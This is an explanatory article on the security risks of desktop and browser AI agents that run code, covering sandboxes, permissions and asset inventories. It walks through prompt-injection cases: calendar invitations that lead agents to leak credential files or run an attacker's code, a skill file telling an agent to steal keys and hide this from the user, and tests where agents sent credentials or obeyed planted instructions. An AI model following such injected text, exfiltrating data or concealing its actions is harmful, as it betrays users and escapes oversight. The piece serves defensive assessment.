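# The threat surface of desktop AI agents that write and run code

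## What desktop agents are and how they differ from browser agents

A desktop agent is an installed application that lets a language model read local files, run commands or operate other programs on a person's computer. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the code editor Cursor and Manus's desktop app are all desktop agents in at least some of their settings. A browser agent acts through web pages. It can be a browser extension, a browser with a built-in agent, or a browser that runs on a remote server.

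Desktop agents and browser agents both read material that strangers wrote and can act on it with little supervision, but they differ in how much of the computer a wrong action can affect. The browser separates a browser agent from the machine, while a desktop agent may be separated from it by a technical barrier, a series of approval prompts, or nothing. This difference shapes the agent's threat surface, which includes every point where an attacker or an error can cause harm and everything within reach of those points.

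### One request through the agent loop

Suppose someone opens a desktop agent in a folder of supplier invoices and types "sort these invoices and build me a summary tool". The request starts the agent loop, a cycle in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in detail for OpenAI's agent.

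The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, carries out its actions and enforces permissions. In Codex, the harness first assembles a prompt from the definitions of the available tools, a description of the file and network limits, instructions on when to ask the user for permission, the current folder, and lastly the user's message. The model then returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call.

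The model will probably first request a listing of the folder. It can only output text, so the harness runs the command as a process on the computer, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Using the file names, the model then requests the contents of a few PDFs, followed by commands to rename and move files. Manus' *Introducing My Computer* advertises almost the same job, in which the agent renames hundreds of invoices for an accountant in minutes with a few terminal commands.

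The summary tool takes more rounds. The model writes a short Python program, the harness saves and runs it, the program crashes on an invoice that has no date, and the harness adds the error message to the next prompt. Bolin notes that a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a message without one and control returns to the user.

Each new prompt in this cycle contains the previous one until the conversation grows so long that the harness condenses it. The contents of an invoice therefore reach the model in the same prompt as the user's request. Codex labels the parts and ranks instructions by weight, but the labels only guide the model, which can misjudge them. This makes prompt injection possible, where text the agent reads causes the model to follow instructions from someone other than its user. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the launch announcement for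 that product, warns of this risk from internet content. An invoice that arrived by email and has been in the folder since March could also contain such text.

The loop also leaves code behind. Generated code means any command, script, program or configuration the agent writes, whether it runs once or is kept. The renaming commands finish in a second, but the summary program stays in the folder, and its owner may start it next month with no agent running.

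### Whose permissions the code has

On Windows, macOS and Linux, an ordinary program runs under the account of the person who started it. Whether the program can open a file depends mostly on that account's permissions, and much less on which program it is. This protects people who share a machine from one another but does little to protect them from their own software. A script written by a model can open any document the user can, just as a word processor can, because the agent's harness is an ordinary program and the processes it starts inherit its rights.

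According to Manus's documentation as of November 2026, commands in Full access mode run with the permissions of the user's account and need no approval. The two more restrictive modes limit commands' ability to change files outside the chosen folder and require approval for network use, but commands can still read anything the account can open. Codex had a similar default that month. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers and build tools depend on files scattered around the machine, so confining reads to the project would break a lot of normal work. As a result, commands may also be able to read configuration files containing passwords for online services.

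A program needs separate approval to get administrator rights, which it must have to alter the system itself, and the operating system may ask for confirmation when an application first opens certain folders. These limits give most people only modest protection, because their documents and saved logins are in their ordinary account, where administrator rights aren't needed.

A web page gets far less trust than a desktop program. Browser makers assume that any page could be hostile, so modern browsers run a page's code in a separate process with most operating-system rights removed. To get a local file, that process has to go through a more privileged part of the browser, which normally hands over only what the user has picked in a dialog. This technique, called process sandboxing, protects the computer from the page.

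The same-origin rule protects websites from one another. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port. Script from one origin cannot normally read the pages or stored data of another, so a shop's page cannot read the bank statement open in the next tab. The shop's page can often still send a request to the bank's site, but cannot read the reply unless the bank's site permits it.

With a browser agent, the process sandbox still keeps page code away from the disk, but the same-origin rule gives less protection because it applies to scripts. An agent that operates the browser for the user can read one tab and type what it found into another, even when the rule would stop a script from moving that information. Its blast radius, the most damage one failure could do, therefore includes every site where the user is logged in. With online banking or work email, that damage can be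 worse than the loss of a few files.

A browser agent given the invoice request could sort attachments in webmail and build a summary in an online spreadsheet. It could not rename files in a local folder or start Python on the computer unless another component gave it that ability. A desktop agent can do both, and often more. Anthropic describes Claude Code writing the code for a Mac app, compiling it, launching it and clicking through every button in one conversation. Many desktop agents can also control a browser, so a single attack or mistake could affect both the user's online accounts and their local files.

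### Sandboxes, and the tools they miss

Makers of desktop agents restore some of the browser's protection by running generated code in a sandbox, an execution environment in which something outside the code enforces limits on files, network or processes. An instruction in the prompt to leave the tax folder alone is not a sandbox, because only the model's compliance upholds it. Approval prompts are a separate control. In its Codex documentation, OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them.

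A product can have a sandbox and still run some of its tools outside it. This usually involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server may be a small program on the user's own computer. In January 2026 Bolin wrote that the Codex sandbox applied only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from MCP servers had to enforce their own limits. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a similar split. In sessions that run on the user's device, shell commands execute in a virtual machine, while local MCP servers run directly on the device. The same agent can therefore run the invoice script inside a sandbox and, a minute later, call an accounting plug-in that runs outside it.

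### Five layouts

An agent's loop and the code it generates can run in different places, and marketing names rarely indicate where either one runs. Most current agents fit one of five layouts. In the table, "host" means the user's actual computer and operating system.

| Layout | Where the agent loop runs | Where generated code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Web chat with a server container | The provider's servers | A container or virtual machine on the servers |
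| Browser agent | The browser, its extension or the provider's servers | Inside web pages or on a server; normally not on the host |
| Desktop agent on the host | The host | The host, with the user's rights |
| Desktop agent with a local sandbox or virtual machine | The host | A restricted environment on the same computer |
| Cloud agent that reaches the computer through a desktop app | The provider's servers | The provider's servers or, in some products, the host |

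The model usually runs on a provider's servers, whichever layout applies, so "local" describes where commands execute and doesn't guarantee that data stays on the machine. Codex on a laptop, for example, runs its loop locally but sends each prompt over the network, including the text of any file it has read. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* states that the company may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally.

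In a **web chat with a server container**, the user uploads the invoices and downloads the results. Cloudflare's *Sandbox* documentation for agent developers describes a typical setup, in which the model gets a single tool that runs commands in a Linux environment with its own virtual machine. That environment cannot read the agent's storage or credentials, and it can reach the internet only if the developer allows it. A faulty command there damages a temporary copy of the files, but the uploaded data and any online accounts the user has connected to the chat are still at risk.

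Browser agents have become harder to distinguish from desktop agents. In July 2026, OpenAI put a browser inside its desktop app, updated its Chrome extension and announced that it would begin retiring Atlas, its standalone browser, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Anthropic's Chrome side panel can read the current tab by itself, but according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* (as of November 2026), the desktop app must be open before the agent can control a browser as part of a task. Anyone assessing a browser extension should therefore check whether it is also the front end of a desktop agent.

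When a **desktop agent runs on the host**, the invoice commands run with the rights described above. Users can end up in this layout without choosing it. For example, local sandboxing was off by default when GitHub (2026) announced it for its Copilot app on September 23, 2026, and users had to switch it on for each project.

**Desktop agent with a local sandbox or virtual machine.** Codex runs commands in the user's existing environment and restricts them using operating system features. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that, by default, commands in a code project can write within that project and have no network access. Cowork's local sessions run code in a Linux virtual machine, but the agent loop stays on the host and reads and writes connected folders from there. Both designs restrict code only while it runs inside the sandbox or virtual machine. If the user later double-clicks the summary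 tool, it runs with the user's ordinary permissions.

Some cloud agents reach the user's computer through a desktop app. New Cowork tasks on Anthropic's individual paid plans have worked this way since October 6, 2026. The agent loop and the code it generates both run on Anthropic's servers, and the desktop app gives access to the folders the user has connected. Manus also plans each step in its own cloud, but for local tasks the resulting commands run on the user's machine. The potential damage depends more on where the generated code runs than on where the loop runs. A runaway script in Cowork's cloud sandbox damages a temporary environment, although the connected folders are exposed through the file tools, while the same script in Manus' Full access mode can change anything the user can change.

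### From terminal tools to general agents

The early products ran in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands. Anthropic released Claude Code there as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI launched the terminal version of Codex in April. Developers soon used Claude Code for much more than programming, and Anthropic says this is why it built Cowork. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) argued that Claude Code had been a general agent all along, able to help with nearly anything that terminal commands can do, "provided you know what you're doing with it".

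In 2026 the makers began removing that condition. InfoQ's *Anthropic announces Claude CoWork* (2026) dates Cowork's macOS release to January 12, and the Windows version followed on February 10. Nolan's *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (2026) reported the Codex app's release on February 2, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) dates the Windows version to March 4. Manus ran entirely in the cloud until it released My Computer on March 16, according to the company's post quoted in TestingCatalog's *Manus launches My Computer with local AI agent on desktop* (2026). By July, when OpenAI merged the Codex app into its ChatGPT desktop app, it counted more than 5 million weekly Codex users, over a million of whom used Codex for work other than software development.

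That last figure matters for security because a developer who sees a request to run a shell command has some chance of understanding it, while an accountant working through a folder of invoices may have none. The command runs with the same rights on either machine.

### Attackers, mistakes and misuse

Harm from a desktop agent can start with an outside attacker, a mistake by the agent, or misuse by the user. In the invoice folder, an attacker might send a bill whose text directs the model to collect other files. The model might also mistake two different invoices with the same number for duplicates and delete one. Anthropic warned at Cowork's launch that the agent can delete local files if instructed to and might misinterpret its instructions. InfoQ relayed a user complaint that Cowork had "consumed 11GB of files accidentally", though the report is second-hand and does not make clear what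 happened to the files. Misuse occurs when the agent correctly carries out an improper request, for example when an employee has it gather client records before leaving for a competitor.

The distinction matters because a defence against one source of harm may not work against another. A sandbox limits a hijacked agent and a confused one equally, since its rules apply regardless of why a command runs. An approval prompt helps against mistakes and attacks if the person reading it understands the command, but it doesn't prevent misuse, because the person misusing the agent is the one approving its commands. To prevent misuse, an employer has to rely on settings that the user cannot change. For example, GitHub lets enterprise settings tighten a project's sandbox, and Anthropic lets organisations decide whether members may run cloud sessions without approving each call.

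## Listing what the agent can reach

An assessment of a desktop agent begins with an inventory of the specific computer it runs on. For each asset, the assessor records whether the agent can read it, change it or send it out. The same list covers attacks, mistakes and misuse, because all three rely on access the agent already has.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* sorts an agent's tools into read tools, which open an inbox or take a screenshot, and write tools, which delete a file, run a command or click on the screen. The inventory needs a separate entry for sending, because sending can look like reading. When an agent opens a web page, it sends the page's address to the site that hosts it, and that address can contain text the agent copied from a file. "Send" here means passing data to anyone other than the model's provider, which receives most of what the agent reads anyway.

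### Filling in the entries

An entry of "no" should mean that a technical limit prevents the action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, as Anthropic described it in November 2026, the file tools need the user's approval to read or write outside the folder where the user started the agent. A shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can, so the entry for changing the rest of the disk should be "if approved".

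The assessor also has to check each tool separately. In October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was off by default and covered only shell commands when switched on. According to Anthropic, a sandbox rule that stops commands from reading a file doesn't stop the agent's own file-reading tool, and a list of permitted websites for commands doesn't limit its web-fetching tool. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, from the University of Vermont, describes assuming that the sandbox restricts everything as the most common mistake. Each entry in the list should be based on the least restricted tool that can reach the asset.

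**Project files** are what the agent is there to work on, but some also contain instructions for other programs, such as editor settings or hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. A command that could edit these files might gain more access the next time those programs use them. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks commands from changing them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in May 2026 Codex kept Git's folder and its own settings folder read-only inside an otherwise writable project.

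For the rest of the disk, the list usually needs separate entries for what the agent can read and what it can change. In October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox let commands read almost the whole computer, as Codex did by default, but limited writing to the working folder and a few others.

**Stored keys and tokens** are the passwords that programs use, often kept in small text files in the home folder. That October, Claude Code had no built-in list of such files to block, so its sandbox protected only the ones the user named. Codex users can likewise mark paths as unreadable in a permission profile, according to OpenAI. The inventory should also record what each key gives access to, because a key that can delete a company's servers matters far more than one that can only read a folder of website images, and the two files may look identical.

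When a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser returns with every request to keep the user signed in. Someone with a copy of the cookie can often act as the user without knowing the password. Browsers keep cookies in a profile folder on the disk, so an agent that can read the whole disk may be able to reach the user's sessions, although some systems encrypt the cookies. When OpenAI closed its Atlas browser in August 2026, it advised organisations to remind users that cookie and session files are sensitive.

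The **local network** includes printers, file servers and the router, as well as programs on the same computer that listen on loopback, the address local programs use to talk to each other. Many of these accept any request from the same computer or network. In May 2026, Codex commands could connect anywhere if the user switched on network access, unless the user also enabled a separate network proxy, which blocks loopback and private addresses by default. Cowork's cloud sessions cannot reach the user's home or company network.

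Scheduled jobs need two entries. One covers the operating system's scheduler and startup files, where a single change can make a program run every morning with the user's full rights. The other covers the agent's own schedule. Cowork's scheduled tasks run in the cloud even when the computer is off, so the assessor should note which accounts those tasks can use unsupervised.

### Three agents compared

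The table applies this list to three agents. The first, a browser agent, works in the user's everyday browser profile. The second runs commands on the host with no sandbox. The third can read and write one folder and has no network access, connected accounts or screen control. These limits apply to all its tools.

| Asset | Browser agent | Desktop agent with host commands | Desktop agent limited to one folder |
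|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | Only copies on websites or files the user uploads | Read, change, send | Read, change |
| Rest of the disk | Normally nothing | Read, change, send, within the account's rights | Nothing |
| Stored keys and tokens | Only those visible on a web page | Read, change, send | Only those saved in the folder |
| Signed-in web sessions | Read, change, send | Often possible through the browser or its stored cookies | Nothing |
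| Other applications | Web applications only | Start them and change their files and settings | Nothing |
| Local network | Pages the browser can open, such as a router's settings | Any service the computer can reach | Nothing |
| Scheduled jobs | Only those in web services | Create, change, delete | Nothing directly, but an existing job may run a file the agent changed |

Few agents match the last column when first installed. Codex and Claude Code fall somewhere between the second and third columns because of their default read access, and each connected account or plug-in adds another entry.

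### One laptop, worked through

Suppose a laptop has a website project, a cloud key in the home folder and a browser tab open to the owner's webmail. Anyone with the key can manage the servers that run the website.

The browser agent can read the owner's mail, reply to it, delete messages and perhaps forward everything to a new address. Other services send password-reset links by email, so an agent that controls the mailbox can also take over the owner's accounts on those services. It cannot reach the project or the key unless the owner once emailed a copy.

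A desktop agent with host commands can alter or delete the project, and it can read the key and send it away. Anthropic tested almost this case in a February 2026 internal exercise, described in its *How we contain Claude across products*. A researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prepared prompt that mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent can read and which network destinations it can reach would work in such a case. On the example laptop, the thief could keep using the key from any computer after the session ended, until the owner cancelled it.

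The agent limited to one folder can damage the project but cannot read the key or the mail. However, developers sometimes save a key in a project's configuration file, where the agent could read it. The sandbox also no longer limits the agent's code if the owner later runs it outside the sandbox.

The owner can shrink all three inventories before changing any of the agent's settings. Replacing the key with one that expires after an hour and can only update the website limits what a thief could do with it. A separate browser profile with no webmail login keeps the browser agent out of the mailbox, and both limits hold even if the model misbehaves.

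### Whether a browser agent is safer

The case for the browser agent is that it can do less than a desktop agent. OpenAI stated that the agent in Atlas could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other applications or the file system. Without a shell, such an agent could not wipe a disk by running a mistaken command.

The argument that the browser agent is riskier depends on its signed-in sessions. In the worked example, the folder-limited desktop agent has none, while the browser agent can reach the mailbox and any other account where the owner is logged in. If a stranger reads the owner's private messages, the exposure can't be undone, whereas the owner can restore a deleted project from a backup.

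This argument is weaker in practice because a tightly confined desktop agent can't do much of what people want. It can total invoices but can't email the result, so the user connects a mail account, which gives the agent a session. Browser agents can also run without the user's sessions. Atlas, for example, had a logged-out mode in which the agent used none of the user's existing cookies. A fair comparison has to use the settings people will keep using.

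Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* offers a more precise way to describe what a browser agent can do with sessions. The security firm divides the system into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent loop. Third-party servers run the model. Browsing origins are the websites the person uses, with each site as its own zone. The external network is everything else, including pages an attacker controls. Data that moves between these zones without adequate checks falls into one of four violation classes:

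- INJECTION puts outside material into the chat context, for example when the agent opens a stranger's web page or PDF.
- CTX_IN brings private data from a website into the chat context.
- REV_CTX_IN uses the chat context to change something on the browsing side, such as which account the user is logged into.
- CTX_OUT puts data from the chat context into a request to the outside.

CTX_IN, REV_CTX_IN and CTX_OUT correspond closely to the inventory's read, change and send. INJECTION lets someone else direct those abilities, but does limited harm alone. Trail of Bits used it to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin had walked on the Moon. Combined with CTX_OUT, it leaked the conversation. When CTX_IN was also added, the agent fetched private data from a site where the user was logged in and sent it to the attacker. This worked because the browsers automatically attached the user's cookies to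 the agent's requests. In another test, a malicious page made the agent log the user into the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information.

Trail of Bits found these paths in several products. It does not name the browsers, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, and it gives no success rates for the attacks.

One of its proposed fixes is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser instance without the user's cookies, which blocks both CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN but removes much of the convenience. Another would extend the same-origin rule to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the chat. If the list had one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin. If it had more, the agent could send none, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

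A rule limiting the agent to one origin would stop a shopping page from extracting bank data, but it would also stop the agent from copying an order from webmail into an online spreadsheet. It would not stop attacks within a single site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or message snippets. Trail of Bits notes that the stolen data could be sent out through Instagram's own chat, which the rule would permit.

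### From a calendar invitation to the disk

The model's four zones leave out the computer's own disk. The same firm's audit of Perplexity's Comet browser, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026), instead treats the user's machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, as one zone and Perplexity's servers as another.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* shows why a list of what a browser agent can reach should include the computer's files. The researchers sent a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and hidden instructions below. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent followed those instructions to a website that the researchers controlled. The site directed the agent to the computer's folders, where it found and opened a file of credentials and put the contents into the address of another web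 page. Loading that page sent the data to the researchers. Zenity calls the attack "zero-click", meaning that the user did nothing beyond making the original request.

Comet could do this because a browser can display local folders when its user types a file address. Browser security rules normally prevent a web page from opening such an address, but Comet's agent navigated with the user's authority. The process sandbox around the page remained intact but didn't stop the agent, which ran outside it.

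Zenity used its own test accounts and a file of dummy credentials, and it refined the invitation over repeated attempts. The demonstration shows what the agent could reach but does not estimate how often such an attack would succeed against ordinary users. Zenity reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 22, 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and changed the browser's code to stop the agent from opening local file addresses, though people can still open them by hand. The first version of the fix was incomplete, and Zenity confirmed a working one on February 13, 2026.

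Zenity (2026) announced the flaw on March 3 as part of a family it named PleaseFix, which affected several agentic browsers. Another attack in the family targeted a password manager. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* explains that the attacker could steal stored credentials or take over the account by misusing access the user had already granted, with no flaw in the password manager. An unlocked password manager within the agent's reach therefore adds every login it contains to the inventory.

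Atlas's agent had no access to the file system, while Comet's did until Perplexity blocked it. Both are called browser agents, so the assessor can't fill in the "rest of the disk" row from that label and has to check each product. Trail of Bits also describes a slower way to reach the disk. Many agentic browsers run weeks or months behind on security patches, so a hijacked agent could open a page that exploits a known flaw in the browser itself.

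Desktop agents are also gaining access to browser sessions. OpenAI says users can sign in to websites in the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser, and the agent can start downloads there.

### Screen control

An agent with screen control, which vendors call "computer use", takes screenshots, then clicks and types as a person would. Anthropic added it to Cowork and Claude Code on March 23, 2026 (Anthropic, *Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026). On a Mac, the user must grant two system permissions, one to record the screen and one to operate other applications.

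Folder limits don't restrict what the agent can reach through screen control. The operating system stops a sandboxed command from opening a file outside its folder, but if the agent clicks "Open" in a word processor, the word processor opens the file with its own rights. According to Anthropic's November 2026 guidance for Cowork, the agent can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders through applications the user has approved. The permission prompt that normally appears before a permanent deletion doesn't cover screen control either.

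Per-application approval replaces the folder as the main limit, so the inventory has to list what each approved application can reach. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes the warnings that Claude Code showed before the user approved certain applications, in the version current in June 2026. It warned that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file, that terminals and code editors are equivalent to shell access, and that System Settings can change the system. That version also restricted the agent to viewing in browsers and to clicking in terminals and code editors.

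In June 2026, Codex's screen control could not operate terminal applications or Codex itself, enter administrator credentials, or approve the operating system's security prompts, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*. It could act on websites where the user was already signed in. Users could choose "Always allow" for an application, and that choice carried over to later tasks, so an assessor should check the saved list of allowed applications as well as watch the prompts.

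Per-application approval does not fully limit what the agent can reach, even when it works as designed. Clicking a link in an approved mail program can open a browser the user never approved. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* acknowledges that the browser window can be hidden from the agent but the link cannot be stopped from opening. Screenshots also capture whatever is visible in the approved applications, whether or not the task needs it.

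The user may not be watching when this happens. On recent versions of macOS, Cowork operates applications in background windows by default while the user does something else. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported in May that Codex could take a task from the user's phone and carry it out on a locked Mac with its screen off. On the example laptop, approving Finder and a text editor would let the folder-limited agent reach the cloud key again, even though its sandbox settings hadn't changed.

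### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It argues that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and gain more access. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss, which can rise even as the agent becomes more reliable. This table illustrates the effect with invented figures.

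| Setup | Harmful failures per 10,000 tasks | Average damage per failure | Expected loss per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model, project folder only | 10 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Better model, with webmail and the cloud key | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Better model, project folder only | 1 | $200 | $200 |

The better model fails a tenth as often, but its expected loss is 25 times as high because its owner gave it more access in response to the improvement. Use tends to grow as well. If that owner also gives the model five times as many tasks, the expected loss over the same period reaches $250,000.

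Multiplying the failure rate by the blast radius gives an average loss, which can look small even if a single failure would bankrupt a small business. The blast radius is therefore worth considering separately, even when failure seems unlikely. The failure rate also describes ordinary tasks, whereas an attacker can choose the input. Zenity's researchers could try their invitation on their own copy of Comet until it worked reliably, and Anthropic's credential test succeeded in 96% of its runs.

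Users can rarely measure an agent's failure rate and have little influence over it. They have much more control over the damage a failure can do, because they decide which folders, keys and sessions the agent can reach. Anthropic similarly points out that credentials can't be stolen from a sandbox they never enter.

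## Tracing how outside content can direct the agent

The second task in an assessment is to work out who besides the user can influence the agent. The assessor lists every source of text that other people can write and the agent can read, then traces each one to the actions it could trigger. Each path depends on three things, and removing any one of them breaks it: a place where other people can leave text, a tool that brings the text into the prompt, and a tool that can do something consequential.

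The owner of the example laptop might publish a support email address for the website. If the agent can read that mailbox and run commands on the host, anyone who knows the address has a path to the cloud key in the home folder. If the agent can only read mail and save drafts, a hostile message can at worst produce a bad draft.

### Sources that strangers can write to

The assessor can build the list by checking what each of the agent's tools reads. Most desktop agents have some version of these sources.

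| Source | Who can write to it | How it reaches the model | An action it could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | The agent opens the page | Sending data in the address of another page |
| Mail and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | The user asks for a summary or reply | Forwarding private messages |
| Calendar entries | Anyone who can send an invitation | The agent checks the schedule | Running a local program |
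| Issues, the bug reports and requests on a software project | On many public projects, anyone with an account | The user asks the agent to fix one | Changing code or reading keys |
| README files, which introduce a project | Its maintainers and anyone whose changes they accept | The agent reads the file to learn how the project works | Running a command the file recommends |
| Agent instruction files | The same people | The harness loads them when a session starts | Anything the agent's tools allow |
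| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the MCP server | The harness puts them in the prompt | Misusing a different tool |
| Synced preferences and saved memories | Anyone with access to the account, or the agent itself after an earlier injection | The harness adds them to later sessions, sometimes on other computers | Repeating an old instruction |

Instruction files, tool descriptions and preferences are easy to overlook because they enter the prompt without anyone requesting them. A tool description can influence the model even if the user never calls the tool.

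Preferences and memories also make an injection harder to remove. If a hostile email causes the agent to save a new "preference", that preference remains after the email is deleted and may carry over to the user's second computer. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) lists persistent prompt injection among the attacks that researchers demonstrated against Codex that August. The vendors released mitigations, but someone who suspects an injection should still check the agent's saved instructions.

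Messages from other agents can also direct an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, describes a test in which an agent was given a browsing task with no internet connection and a simulated message board in the browser's local storage. The board contained instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. The older GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

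Outside content can direct a browser agent through fewer paths than a desktop agent. A browser agent reads web pages, webmail and online calendars, and the paths from that content normally end in web actions such as sending a message or making a purchase, although in Comet they also reached local files.

### From a calendar entry to a running program

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers packaged so that a user can install them in Anthropic's desktop app with one click. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes how a calendar entry could make one of them run an attacker's code. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* dates the report to February 9, 2026. The path has five steps:

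1. An attacker gets an entry titled "Task Management" into the user's Google Calendar. In plain words, it asks the reader to download a code project and run the project's build file.
2. The user asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it for me".
3. The calendar connector returns the entry, which the harness adds to the prompt alongside the user's request.
4. The model treats the entry as the work the user wants done and chooses a second extension that can run commands.
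5. That extension downloads the project and runs it on the host.

LayerX did not hide or disguise its text. The calendar connector returned an entry, and the second extension, Desktop Commander, ran commands, as it is designed to do. The weakness was that the harness let text from one tool, which strangers can write to, control what the other tool executed. LayerX calls this a trust boundary violation and argues that calendar data should never reach a command-running tool unless the user has given informed consent at least once.

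The extensions also run without a sandbox. LayerX says they have full system privileges, which for an ordinary program means the rights of the user's account. It contrasts them with Chrome extensions, which are just as easy to install but run inside the browser's sandbox. A browser agent with no local tools could have read the same calendar entry and misused the user's web accounts, but it could not have run the build file.

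Calendars are a recurring route for attacks on AI assistants. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* notes that the security firm Miggo had described a flaw in Google's Gemini a month earlier, in which calendar invitations could expose private data. Many people let strangers add invitations to their calendars, and an assistant that manages a schedule has to read them.

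### The severity score

LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula for rating software flaws. According to BeyondMachines, the researchers assigned the score themselves, and the flaw is not in the public CVE vulnerability catalogue. A third-party advisory, Monachus Solutions' *Zero-Click Remote Code Execution in Claude Desktop Extensions* (2026), lists the ratings behind a score of 10: the attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, requires no action by the user, and can do serious damage beyond the vulnerable program.

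The rating for user action is debatable, because the attack works only after the user asks Claude to deal with the calendar. Changing only that rating to "required" lowers the score to 9.6, which is still critical.

CVSS also scores a flaw as if the vulnerable setup were already in place, so the score does not reflect how many people have installed both a calendar connector and an extension that runs commands. LayerX estimates that the affected extensions have more than 10,000 active users, but its report describes a demonstration, not attacks on those users. Anyone without a command-running extension can disregard this path, but the score may be about right for someone who has one and gives the agent vague requests.

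### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic declined to fix the problem, saying it was outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is designed to withstand.

The first argument for Anthropic's position is that the user deliberately installed Desktop Commander, a tool for running commands. If that user tells the assistant to act on a calendar, Anthropic can't know which entries the user meant to include. A strict barrier between calendar data and command-running tools would also block useful work. For example, someone might keep a calendar reminder to run a backup script every Friday, which counts against LayerX's claim that there is no legitimate scenario in which calendar data should pass automatically to such a tool.

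The case for LayerX's position is that the user agreed to each tool separately, but not to the combination. A person who installs a calendar connector expects it to show appointments, and one-click installation gives little indication that an appointment could now start a program. Only the harness handles both tools, so its maker is best placed to put a check between them. The Friday backup could still run with such a check in place, since the harness could ask for confirmation only when an entry comes from someone other than the calendar's owner.

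Anthropic is right that the command-running tool did what it was installed to do, and LayerX is right that the user had no good way to foresee the result. Placing the attack outside the threat model leaves the user responsible for preventing it but doesn't reduce the danger. The simplest ways to prevent it are to remove the command-running extension or to use it only in sessions that have no access to mail, calendars or the web. An approval prompt before each command also helps if the user reads it.

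In October 2026, local MCP servers still ran outside Cowork's virtual machine, which was the main condition for the attack. Newer Claude models resist injected instructions much better in tests, so LayerX's entry may fail more often now, but this improvement doesn't put a boundary between the two tools.

### Files that coding agents trust

Software projects contain many files that influence an agent. In May 2026, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra sorted these files for Google in *Beyond source code* into those that execute, instruct, connect and extend. Files that execute can start a program when someone opens the project, without the model deciding to. Files that extend are add-ons for editors and browsers. Files that instruct or connect matter most for tracing text, because they shape what the model is told and where its prompts go.

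One malicious file was a skill, a reusable set of instructions for doing a task. It contained instructions for the agent to collect keys, tokens and configuration files and send them to an outside address. The text labeled this work as maintenance and included advice not to mention it to the user. The file had been on VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files with many antivirus programs, for nearly two months without any of them flagging it. Antivirus software mostly looks for known malicious code, so it has little to match in a paragraph of ordinary English.

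Two apparently unrelated settings files made Claude Code send its prompts to a third party's server instead of Anthropic's. Such a server receives the user's prompts and source code, and Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra add that it could plausibly send back malicious instructions. An attacker who controls the server supplies the model's replies, so they don't have to hide text in a document and hope that the model obeys it.

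Google sells the analysis tool that flagged these samples, and individual samples don't show how common such files are. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report a steady rise in risky or malicious skill files since the start of 2026, but caution that not all of them were necessarily harmful. They sensibly advise teams, whichever tool they buy, to decide which agent-facing files a project may contain and to review every change to those files before accepting it. Someone working alone can at least open these files in a plain text viewer before starting an agent in a downloaded project.

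### A README that misled a security review

An ordinary README can also direct an agent, so checking only the special files is not enough. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a test in which coding agents reviewing a software library for security problems ran an attacker's program hidden in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* attributes the report to Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov and dates it to July 8, 2026.

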